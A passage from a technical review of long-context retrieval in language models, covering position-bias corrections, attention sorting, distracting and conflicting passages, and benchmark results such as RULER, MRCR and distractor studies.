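|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 71.9% → 66.4% | 47.3% → 56.2% | 50.7% → 51.8% | 56.6% → 58.1% |
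| Tulu, Natural Questions | 56.9% → 57.2% | 35.3% → 43.1% | 46.6% → 61.5% | 46.3% → 53.9% |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7% → 57.8% | 43.6% → 51.2% | 60.2% → 68.8% | 52.5% → 59.3% |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4% → 82.2% | 60.3% → 75.2% | 95.8% → 96.1% | 78.8% → 84.5% |

The correction raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points in every case when the relevant document was in the middle of the context. But for Vicuna on Natural Questions, accuracy fell when the document was at the beginning, which cancelled much of the gain, and the average improved by only 1.5 points. Accuracy still varied with position after the correction, by as much as 21 points for Tulu on SynthWiki.

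### Scaling one channel of the hidden state

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, studied the effect of the causal mask inside Mistral-7B, using a key-value lookup task with 50 pairs. In layers 2 to 8 only, they changed the mask so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend only to that pair, as if it came first in the list. Attention to the pair in layers 15 to 20 then rose, as did accuracy, wherever the pair was in the list. The mask in those later layers was unchanged, so the hidden states must have carried the position information forward.

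Yu and colleagues found individual channels, which are single numbers within the hidden state, whose values rise or fall steadily from the start of the input to the end. Their correction multiplies one such channel by a factor below 1, which can be negative. To choose it, they

1. keep the channels that change steadily with position in more than a quarter of the layers,
2. select the ten with the smoothest curves, and
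3. try each on 100 key-value problems, along with four possible factors, and keep the best combination.

The change affects only the attention of the last token, and only in the middle layers.

The paper's headline gain of 15.2% is in percentage points and comes from key-value lookup with 140 pairs. Average accuracy across positions rose from 82.3% to 97.5% for Gemma-7B and from 50.7% to 65.9% for MPT-30B, but fell from 71.0% to 53.9% for Llama-2-13B. With 20 documents and real questions, the largest average gain was 9.3 points. On LongBench, a collection of 16 more varied tasks, no model's average rose by more than 1.3 points.

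The lookup gains may also be somewhat overstated, since Yu and colleagues chose the channel and factor on problems of the same kind. But their comparison with Ms-PoE, which rescales position encodings instead, shows how much these corrections depend on the model. On the same task, Ms-PoE raised Vicuna-7B from 20.0% to 32.3% and lowered Qwen1.5-7B from 79.6% to 2.2%.

### Reordering documents by attention

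Attention sorting reorders the documents without changing the model. It adds up the attention each document receives while the model generates the first token of an answer, then puts the documents with the most attention at the end, where many models use information best. The model generates an answer from the new order, and the cycle repeats, usually five times. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests with 20 documents, sorting averaged 94.2% for Tulu on SynthWiki, compared with 84.5% for calibration. On Natural Questions, sorting scored 44.6%, compared with 46.3% for leaving the documents in their original order.

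If position bias distorts the attention scores, the first sort may put the gold passage in the wrong place, which could explain why attention sorting needs several cycles. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether one sort would be enough if the scores were corrected. Nearly all the documents in a long prompt are distractors, so the researchers set aside the few that received the most attention and used the rest to estimate how attention varies with position. They then subtracted the estimated curve from the scores, or divided the scores by it, and sorted once.

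The experiments used SynthWiki prompts of about 28,000 tokens, with 200 questions in each of three runs, and tested two models based on Llama 2. LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct has a moderate position bias, while YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k is strongly biased towards the end of the prompt.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
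| One sort with corrected scores | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference for LLaMA because a single ordinary sort already put the gold passage at an average position of 165 out of about 166, which left almost nothing to correct. For YaRN, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five.

Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does more than correct position bias, but they did not measure what else it does. One plausible explanation is that each new order lets the model read a document in a better position and recognise its relevance for the first time. Adjusting the first set of scores cannot do this. Their estimate of the bias may also have been poor, in which case a better one might close more of the gap.

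An automated research system designed and ran these experiments and wrote most of the paper, and the human authors confirmed that the results came from real runs. The system tuned the correction on the same questions it used for the reported results. That would tend to make the correction look better than it is, so the tuning probably doesn't explain the shortfall on YaRN.

### Training with the answer in every place

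Another approach is to fine-tune a model on examples in which the useful text can be anywhere. Yu and colleagues describe one such model, FILM, whose developers varied the position of the key information in the training data and called the method information-intensive (IN2) training. Position-agnostic training similarly teaches a model to pick out the relevant documents in a long context. Hsieh and colleagues point out that these methods require substantial work on data and training, whereas their calibration can be applied to an existing model.

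Small-scale experiments suggest that balanced training data may remove most of the loss in accuracy without removing the underlying bias toward early items. Wu and colleagues' attention-only networks kept this bias even when the answers in training were spread evenly. Salvatore and colleagues' larger models recalled evenly tested lists almost perfectly, but still began with the first items. Neither experiment used long documents with distractors on the same topic, where the bias could matter more.

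### More attention does not always mean better answers

Attention to the right passage affects accuracy, since the model retrieved the correct value more often when Yu and colleagues artificially raised the attention weights on its key-value pair. Giving the correct pair the position encoding of the last pair also raised attention to it somewhat, but accuracy usually remained below the level for pairs at the start or end of the list. The change to the early mask worked better, so the mask's effect on the hidden states is the best-supported cause of the lower accuracy for middle pairs in this lookup task.

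In document question answering, calibrating attention helps a model locate the passage containing the answer more than it helps the model answer correctly. When that passage was in the middle of 20 documents, Vicuna's raw attention ranked it in the top three in 21% of cases, and calibrated attention did so in 68%. Answer accuracy at that position rose only from 47% to 56%. Part of the remaining loss may come from the distractors themselves, or from how the model combines information from the documents.

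The influence curves are weaker evidence about accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues include three Qwen2.5 models among those with broad, often U-shaped influence profiles, but Yu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 is nearly perfect on long-context retrieval tests. Evidently, the middle of a prompt can influence a model less, yet the model can still retrieve information from it when the target is easy to recognise.

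## Which irrelevant passages do harm, and how the harm is measured

Position explains only part of the accuracy that models lose when they read many documents. The loss also depends on the distractors, some of which do far more harm than others. Passages that offer a plausible wrong answer to the question tend to do the most harm. Unrelated text usually does less, and in one well-known study it raised accuracy.

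### One irrelevant sentence

An early test used arithmetic problems instead of documents. Shi, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school problems that models of the time could solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence compared the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years earlier, which doesn't affect the answer.

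With a worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95% of the original problems. Shi and colleagues then wrote many versions of the extra sentence for each problem. Of the problems that the models originally solved with a basic prompt, no more than 18% were still solved with every version. This measure is strict because a single failure counts against the whole problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve 40 in a row only 13% of the time. The result therefore shows that the models were inconsistent, but they may still have solved most versions.

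The harm depended on how many words the irrelevant sentence shared with the problem. The size of the numbers in the sentence made no notable difference. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did including an irrelevant sentence in the worked example.

### Hard and random passages beside the gold passage

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues ran a similar test with retrieved passages and 10,000 questions. They put the gold passage directly before the question and the distractors before the gold passage. The hard distractors came from two retrievers, Contriever and ADORE. ADORE's training included passages that look relevant but are not, so the researchers wanted to know whether its mistakes would be less harmful. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, accuracy changed as follows:

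| Distractors added | Hard, from ADORE | Hard, from Contriever | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 39.7% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 36.3% | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 8 | not tested | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 14 | not tested | 41.2% | 58.6% |

A single hard distractor from ADORE lowered the score by almost 16 points, and three more lowered it by another 4. ADORE's distractors were slightly more harmful than Contriever's, an early sign that better retrievers can return more harmful distractors.

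The last column is the source of the disputed claim that random passages can raise accuracy. Adding one random passage lowered Llama 2's score by about 8 points, but adding more raised it again, and with 14 it was 2 points higher than with the gold passage alone. MPT-7B gained about 8 points, from a low starting score of 21.5%. Falcon-7B lost accuracy however many random passages the researchers added. The order also mattered, since Llama 2 never regained its original score when the random passages came between the gold passage and the question.

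The paper's headline gain of up to 35% comes from a more realistic test, in which the prompt contained whatever the retriever had found, whether or not it included the answer. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly. With 15 random passages placed before those four, it answered 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or 35% of the starting score. Using ten retrieved passages and no random ones raised accuracy only to 21.1%.

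The improvement does not seem to come from the content of the random passages. In the same test, 15 passages from Reddit gave 27.9% and 15 passages of random words gave 26.3%.

Cuconasu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its attention weights. Earlier work had linked very low attention entropy to degenerate output. When they added random passages to the gold passage, entropy tripled, so the extra text may have stopped the model from concentrating on too few tokens. They say this does not settle the question. Any added text would tend to raise attention entropy, because the model has more tokens to attend to. The explanation also doesn't account for the harm done by the first random passage.

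Another possibility is that extra text made the model less likely to abstain. The prompt included an instruction to give a fixed reply if no document contained the answer, and the scoring counted that reply as wrong. Fewer abstentions could therefore have raised accuracy even if the model was no better at finding answers in the documents, and accuracy figures alone cannot rule this out.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated the experiment and again found that random passages generally helped in the realistic test. Adding 15 random passages to four from Contriever raised accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1%. Most of the repeated results were within about a point of the originals, and the largest difference was just under three points. The original figures therefore look sound, but repeating the same setup can't show that other models or prompts would benefit. The paper's subtitle, *How Experimental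 Settings Shape the Reported Power of Noise*, reflects the same concern.

Measurements inside other models suggest that random text usually does slight harm. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) tracked logits, the scores a model gives words before converting them into probabilities. Irrelevant sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in every model tested except the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

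Related text without the answer sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the language of Russia came before the prompt, its top completions included "Spanish". A related passage can show a model what kind of answer is needed.

### Scoring a passage by its distracting effect

The labels "hard" and "random" put very different passages in the same class. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, instead give each passage a score between 0 and 1. They show a model the question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, and tell it to answer only from the passage or else to abstain with a fixed reply. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not abstain:

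$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p)$$

The calculation takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. The researchers only need the probability it gives to the first token of the abstaining reply. To make sure the passages are irrelevant, they first exclude any that contain the correct answer or that a separate model classifies as implying it.

One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written for the test describes the common but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given this passage, Llama-3.1-8B abstained with probability 0.6875, so the passage's distracting effect was 1 − 0.6875 = 0.3125. For Falcon-3-3B the effect was 1.00, and when that model read the gold passage followed by this one, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A passage about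 other songs by the same singer had an effect of 0.34 on Falcon-3-3B, which answered correctly when that passage followed the gold one.

Amiraz and colleagues collected distractors of six types:

- **Retrieved passages:** the highest-ranked search result that lacks the answer, with or without a reranker (a second model that reorders the results).
- **Answer-skewed results:** passages from a search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's vector, to find text close to the question but far from the answer.
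- **Related topic:** for a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, a passage that gives his son's.
- **Hypothetical:** a different situation in which the answer would be different, such as the fifth-anniversary customs of ancient Rome for a question about anniversary gifts today.
- **Negation:** a wrong answer that the passage says is wrong.
- **Modal statement:** a wrong answer that the passage presents as only a possibility.

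Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the passages of the last four types. Among these, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. A passage seems to distract more when it offers a wrong answer to the question, even a hedged one, than when it is merely on the same topic. In the lighthouse example, a passage saying that the lamp at Tarn Ness may have been lit in 1890 would probably mislead a model more than one giving the true date for Skarra Point.

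The retriever with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one. A test set built only from search results would therefore miss many of the most harmful distractors.

### Agreement between models

Amiraz and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They found very high rank correlations between the models' scores, meaning that passages that were more distracting for one model were usually more distracting for the others. They concluded that the effect depends mostly on the passage.

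The size of the effect can still vary a lot between models. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored at least 0.97 for all three models with 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, but all seven ranked it above the passage about the singer's other songs. The score is therefore better for comparing two passages than for predicting whether a given model will make a mistake. A high score can also reflect a failure to follow instructions, as with Falcon-3-3B, which scored high on almost every passage because it often answered regardless of what the passage contained.

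A passage that distracts a model on its own might do nothing once the correct answer is also in the prompt. To check this, the researchers paired the gold passage with either a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). They averaged over both orders to reduce position effects:

| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage alone | Points lost to a hard distractor | Points lost to a weak distractor |
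|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Hard distractors reduced every model's performance far more than weak ones did. The drop from hard distractors was largest for the models with 3 billion parameters and smallest for the model with 70 billion, so greater size reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

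### Reasoning models with irrelevant text

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which might let them identify irrelevant passages. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models from 2025 on 2,766 questions from 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment. They gave each model every question in four conditions: with nothing added, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history and with hard distractors.

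For the retrieval questions, the hard distractors came with the datasets. For most of the other questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote text that resembled the question but did not help answer it. Further checks removed any text that changed the correct answer or revealed it.

These are the results for five of the models on two retrieval datasets:

| Model | MuSiQue: clean, random, hard | MultihopRAG: clean, random, hard |
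|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3%, 85.0%, 37.4% | 84.0%, 81.0%, 33.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0%, 74.0%, 64.3% | 77.0%, 74.0%, 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0%, 69.0%, 67.2% | 70.0%, 41.0%, 63.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0%, 64.0%, 22.2% | 65.0%, 60.0%, 28.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0%, 68.0%, 16.2% | 75.8%, 66.0%, 29.0% |

Random documents lowered every score in the table, so the gain seen in Llama 2 did not appear. Hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores by about 50 points, although it had the highest clean scores of the five. gpt-oss-120b lost much less. The pattern also changed with the questions. On SealQA, a third retrieval dataset, hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only 1.6 points and gpt-oss-120b's by almost 23.

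The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is a relative drop in the harmonic mean of the 11 scores, a kind of average that a single very low score can pull down sharply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.8% on one tool-use task with hard distractors, which pulled its harmonic mean down from 32.4 to 6.3. Its ordinary average fell less, from about 48 to 27, a relative drop of about 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the harmonic mean fell by 9% with random documents, 20% with unrelated chat and 38% with hard distractors.

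Lee and colleagues also claim that random text alone is enough to make models misaligned. One of their examples is Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias. But their results table lists 60.5% as the model's score with hard distractors, and 90.0% as its score with random documents.

Giving the models a retriever and a calculator improved their performance on clean questions but worsened it whenever irrelevant text was present. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early mistake caused by a distractor carries into later steps and also leads the model to retrieve more irrelevant material.

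### Topic separated from length

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) compares hard and random distractors of similar length to separate the effect of topic from that of added length. Its 270 questions are about 85 long documents, such as reports and academic papers. Each question appears with its source document alone, with two or four hard distractors added, and with two or four random ones added. The distractors are whole documents of 10 to 40 pages, and a prompt with four of them typically has more than 120 pages.

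To find hard distractors, the researchers searched for documents on the same topic as the source. They used Claude models to remove any that seemed to contain the answer, limited the overlap in wording with the source, and checked the results by hand. The random distractors were hard distractors for other questions. Both kinds therefore came from the same pool and differed mainly in whether they matched the topic of the question. Another language model marked the answers:

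| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 2 hard | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and 4 hard | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Hard distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3.0 points more than random ones with two distractors, and by 4.1 points more with four. If topic made no difference, a combined gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The other two models showed no consistent gap between hard and random documents, although grok-4.3 lost about 6 points with four hard ones.

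The prompts with hard distractors were about 11% longer with two distractors and 6% longer with four. This probably explains little of the gap for gpt-5-mini, since four random documents tripled the length of the prompt and lowered the model's score by only 1.5 points. But each model answered each prompt only once, so differences of a point or two could easily change in another run.

These losses are much smaller than the 50 points that Gemini-2.5-Pro lost on MuSiQue, but the models and distractors were also different. Luo and colleagues chose documents that shared a topic with the source but did not answer the question, and many may not have suggested a wrong answer either. The results of Amiraz and colleagues suggest that such documents would be only mildly distracting, though nobody has measured how distracting the documents in *MUDDLE* are.

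### Whether more reasoning helps

Longer reasoning accompanies lower accuracy when distractors are present. Lee and colleagues sorted their questions into five groups by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, the models wrote more reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the models were not just responding to the amount of text. They seem to have used the extra reasoning on material that looked useful.

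Lee and colleagues conclude that more computation at answer time makes performance worse in these conditions, but their comparison doesn't hold the question and distractor fixed while changing only the amount of reasoning. A very similar distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer, in which case stopping the model earlier might not help.

Extra computation can help when it is used for separate attempts at the same problem. Shi and colleagues had models solve each arithmetic problem several times and took the most common answer, which improved every prompting method they tried. With 20 attempts, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the irrelevant sentence rarely misled every attempt, though the most common answer can still be wrong. Repeated attempts will help less if a distractor misleads the model in the same way each time.

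*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also used extra attempts on arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts. Its method explores several possible next steps and uses a second model to judge which to continue. This made models notably more robust on problems unlike those in their training data.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Training on hard distractors can help, but much of the benefit may come from teaching models to rely on their own memory. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In one version of the training data, the passages were ordinary search results. In another, they were the most distracting passages the researchers could find, and half the questions also had one relevant passage. The smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, then scored as follows on new questions:

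| Test questions | No fine-tuning | Trained on search results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.9% | 40.7% | 42.8% |
| PopQA | 35.9% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| TriviaQA | 67.8% | 67.6% | 74.5% |
| WebQA | 41.9% | 42.1% | 49.7% |

Training on hard distractors beat training on search results by 2 to 8 points. The gain was largest when no passage contained the answer and the model had to ignore the passages and answer from memory. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 54.1% in those cases, but only from 79.4% to 82.3% when a relevant passage was present. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on hard distractors slightly lowered accuracy on most test sets when a relevant passage was present.

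The comparison is also confounded by how often the training questions had a relevant passage. Half the questions in the hard training set had none. The matching test questions suggest that this was true of only about a fifth of the questions with ordinary search results. The model trained on hard distractors therefore had more practice answering from memory, which could explain part of its advantage even if its distractors were no harder.

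Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to reproduce the answers and the information that supported them. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers. A further version, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information during its reasoning. A second model checked that the information matched the reference. These are the harmonic means over the 11 datasets with hard distractors:

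| Model | Untrained | Better prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores of both Qwen models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. This doesn't contradict the results of Amiraz and colleagues, who trained models to give short factual answers and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Rewarding correct answers produced most of the improvement for the two smaller models, and RARE added about 2 points for each of the three models.

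RARE also reduced the share of reasoning chains in which a distractor misled the model, so it seems to have improved the model's use of sources as well as its recall from memory. But it recovered little of the loss on difficult retrieval questions. With hard distractors, Qwen3-4B's score on MuSiQue rose from 17.5% to 20.5%, compared with 70.0% in the main test without distractors.

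## Near-duplicate, outdated and conflicting copies

Near-duplicates differ from most hard distractors, which a careful reader can dismiss because they don't answer the question. Several near-duplicates can match the question equally well, so the model has to choose between them by a single detail. The best models of 2026 can pick one of eight nearly identical items from a very long text when the prompt specifies which one. The evidence on documents that disagree comes mostly from older models, which often gave more weight to repeated claims.

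### Four versions of one page

Suppose a search returns four pages about a fictional company, in this order:

> Page A: Skarra Ferries in 2024. We sail to nine islands and employ 265 people.
>
> Page B: Skarra Ferries in 2022. We sail to nine islands and employ 212 people.
>
> Page C: Skarra Ferries in 2025. We sail to nine islands and employ 231 people.
>
> Page D: Skarra Ferries in 2023. We sail to nine islands and employ 240 people.

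The question "How many people did Skarra Ferries employ in 2023?" includes the year, which singles out Page D. If the question is "How many people does Skarra Ferries employ?", the model has to compare all four years and take the figure beside the latest. If the pages had no dates, nobody could answer from the text alone.

The old versions also take attention weight away from the gold token. In the earlier softmax example, a gold token that scored 5 received 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens that scored 0. Adding a token that scores 5 from each of three old versions cuts the gold token's share to 9% and gives the three old tokens a combined 28%. These numbers are illustrative and don't predict errors, because a real model can use the year to tell the pages apart.

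Exact copies differ from these conflicting versions. Repeating the gold passage adds no new fact, but repeating a distractor can make a wrong answer look better supported.

### Picking one item out of many alike

The question about 2023 resembles the multi-key test that Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RULER*. They hid sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" in a long text, each giving a number for a different key. The model had to return the number for one key. In the hardest version, these sentences filled the whole context.

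Yi-34B was almost perfect at finding a single sentence that gave the number for a key among essays, but its score fell by about 40 points in the hardest version of the test at 256,000 tokens. It often returned a number that appeared near the correct one in the text, so it seems to have found the right area without identifying the exact key. Some of the loss may have come from exceeding Yi's advertised window of 200,000 tokens. In another test, several sentences gave different numbers for the same key, and the model had to list them all. Yi often repeated some numbers and left out others.

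Yi is an old model, and the test of finding a single sentence no longer separates current models. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores above 98% for most of them and uses multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) as a harder alternative. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) describes OpenAI's version of MRCR, in which the model receives a long artificial conversation where the user asks for short texts, such as a poem about tapirs, and makes the same request several times. The model must then reproduce one of the replies, such as the second poem about tapirs. Every poem about tapirs fits the request, so the model has to keep track of their order.

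The test comes with two, four or eight identical requests and with inputs from 4,000 to a million tokens, according to EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*. The score measures how closely the reply matches the correct text, so 75% does not mean that the model chose the right poem three times in four. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports these results for eight requests:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
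|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself and reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. It lists no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, but a blog post is weaker evidence than a developer's own report.

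Astra's scores suggest that the best models can now distinguish between eight similar items. But MRCR specifies the right item by its position in the conversation. Web pages reach a model in the order the search returns them, so their position doesn't show which one is current.

### The latest value after many updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested whether models can report the newest of many values. They gave models a long list of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art: Braque" followed later by "visual art: Pollock", and asked for the last value of each key. Each key received between 3 and 400 updates, shuffled together with those of the other keys, so the longest lists had 18,400 entries.

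Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log n$$

Here *n* is the number of updates per key, and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Accuracy falls by about as many points from 10 updates to 20 as from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly. At 400 updates, the largest still had fairly high accuracy, while all but one in the next size group had fallen to zero. Among 30 open models, context window size had no significant effect.

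Most errors were old values of the right key. With few updates, the models tended to return a value set shortly before the latest one. With more updates, they returned much older values, and eventually many values that had never appeared in the list. Many models' preference for recent text was not enough to prevent these errors.

Wang and Sun also kept the list the same and changed only how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked about two keys but scored below 5% when asked about all 46. Neither input length nor the number of old values can explain this difference, because only the number of current values the model had to track and report at once changed.

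This makes the result less alarming for ordinary questions. With only two keys to follow, Maverick nearly always found the newest value, even though each key in that experiment had at least 125 updates. A question about one company's staff is closer to that case than to the one with 46 keys. But the length of the values also matters. With 20 updates per key, extending each value from one word to ten brought every model below 40%.

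Telling a model to forget all earlier updates to a key barely helped, raising its score by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors clustered just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake question about the earlier updates and a fake reply, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. But the method weakens the influence of everything before the inserted exchange, so it would also suppress older information that a question needs.

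Reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons. The experiments ended in May 2025, so they do not cover 2026 models. In these experiments, the latest value was by definition the last one in the text. In the ferry example, the newest page comes third, not last, so a model that relied on order would answer with the figure for 2023.

### More copies of the right passage

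Exact copies of the gold passage seem to make little difference when nothing contradicts it. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models one to five documents about fictional events. The models could answer no more than 3% of the questions without documents, so almost every correct answer came from the text. The main comparison used 1,900 questions and three kinds of document set:

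- **Duplicates:** identical copies of one document that contained enough information to answer the question.
- **Paraphrases:** versions of that document that another model had reworded.
- **Diverse documents:** separate documents in different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, each sufficient to answer the question.

Duplicates and paraphrases did not significantly improve accuracy, while diverse documents improved it by 17% to 47%. To check whether the new documents simply stated the answer more literally, the researchers repeated the test on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer verbatim or nearly verbatim. They concluded that the variety of genres still drove the improvement.

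The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. A small model may miss the answer in one document but find it in another, so several differently written documents could help. A larger model that can already answer from the first document would benefit less.

Every document in these prompts supported the answer, so the results do not show what extra copies do among distractors. By the softmax calculation above, three copies of the gold passage would raise the matching tokens' combined share from 13% to 31% among 1,000 unrelated tokens, so copies might help more in a crowded prompt. Ross and colleagues also describe an earlier study, CUE-R, in which copying a retrieved passage did not change accuracy but did affect which passages the model credited for its answer.

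### More copies of a wrong passage

Repetition has more influence when documents disagree. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web passages for each. In one test, the models read only passages that opposed their original answer. These were either different passages or paraphrases of a single one:

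| Model | Agreed with the majority of all passages | Changed its answer after different passages | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 73% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 68% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases of one passage changed more answers than separate passages did, but it took more documents to change each answer. Among the answers that changed, paraphrases took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 documents, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for separate passages.

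Exact copies can also sway a model. Ross and colleagues report that when Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims about invented entities, repeating one source word for word influenced the models as much as agreement between several sources. This finding applies to distractors that suggest an answer. Copies of a page that doesn't suggest one may do little beyond lengthening the prompt, but these experiments did not test that.

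### The majority, the newest or the best source

The first column of the table shows that models' answers often match the majority, but this overstates how much the majority influences them. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on only 12% of the questions after it read the full set of passages. Much of its 69% agreement may therefore come from answers it would have given without the passages, since its training data probably contained similar web pages.

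Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a harder test in which documents can give different answers that are all correct. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has two correct answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Other documents contain an invented year or nothing useful. A model scores only if it gives every valid answer and no invented one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%.

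Two experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, each on 200 questions, varied the number of supporting documents. In one, two answers were correct, and the score fell by up to 8% (apparently percentage points) when one answer gained up to three documents while the other kept one. In the other, each correct answer had one document, and the score fell by 46% when the researchers added up to three documents with a false answer.

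The researchers made these false documents by replacing the correct answer in ordinary pages with a plausible wrong one. Often nothing in the text would reveal the change, just as nothing in the lighthouse prompt shows whether 1884 or 1894 is right. A low score can therefore reflect missing information as well as poor judgement. Conflicting documents can even lower a model's score. On FaithEval, a separate test with conflicting documents and one correct answer, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% without the documents and 21.0% with them.

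Whether models favor newer text is less clear. Naphade found that the first few passages had the most influence, rather than the last ones. But the prompts did not systematically include publication dates or web addresses, so the study cannot show whether a model would follow a 2025 page over a 2022 one.

Some evidence suggests that models neglect source quality. According to Ross and colleagues' summary of a study by Wan and colleagues, models facing conflicting documents mostly followed the text most relevant to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility, such as the publisher. Asking a model which document influenced its answer is also unreliable. In Naphade's test, Llama-3.1-70B correctly named the most influential document for only 26% of questions.

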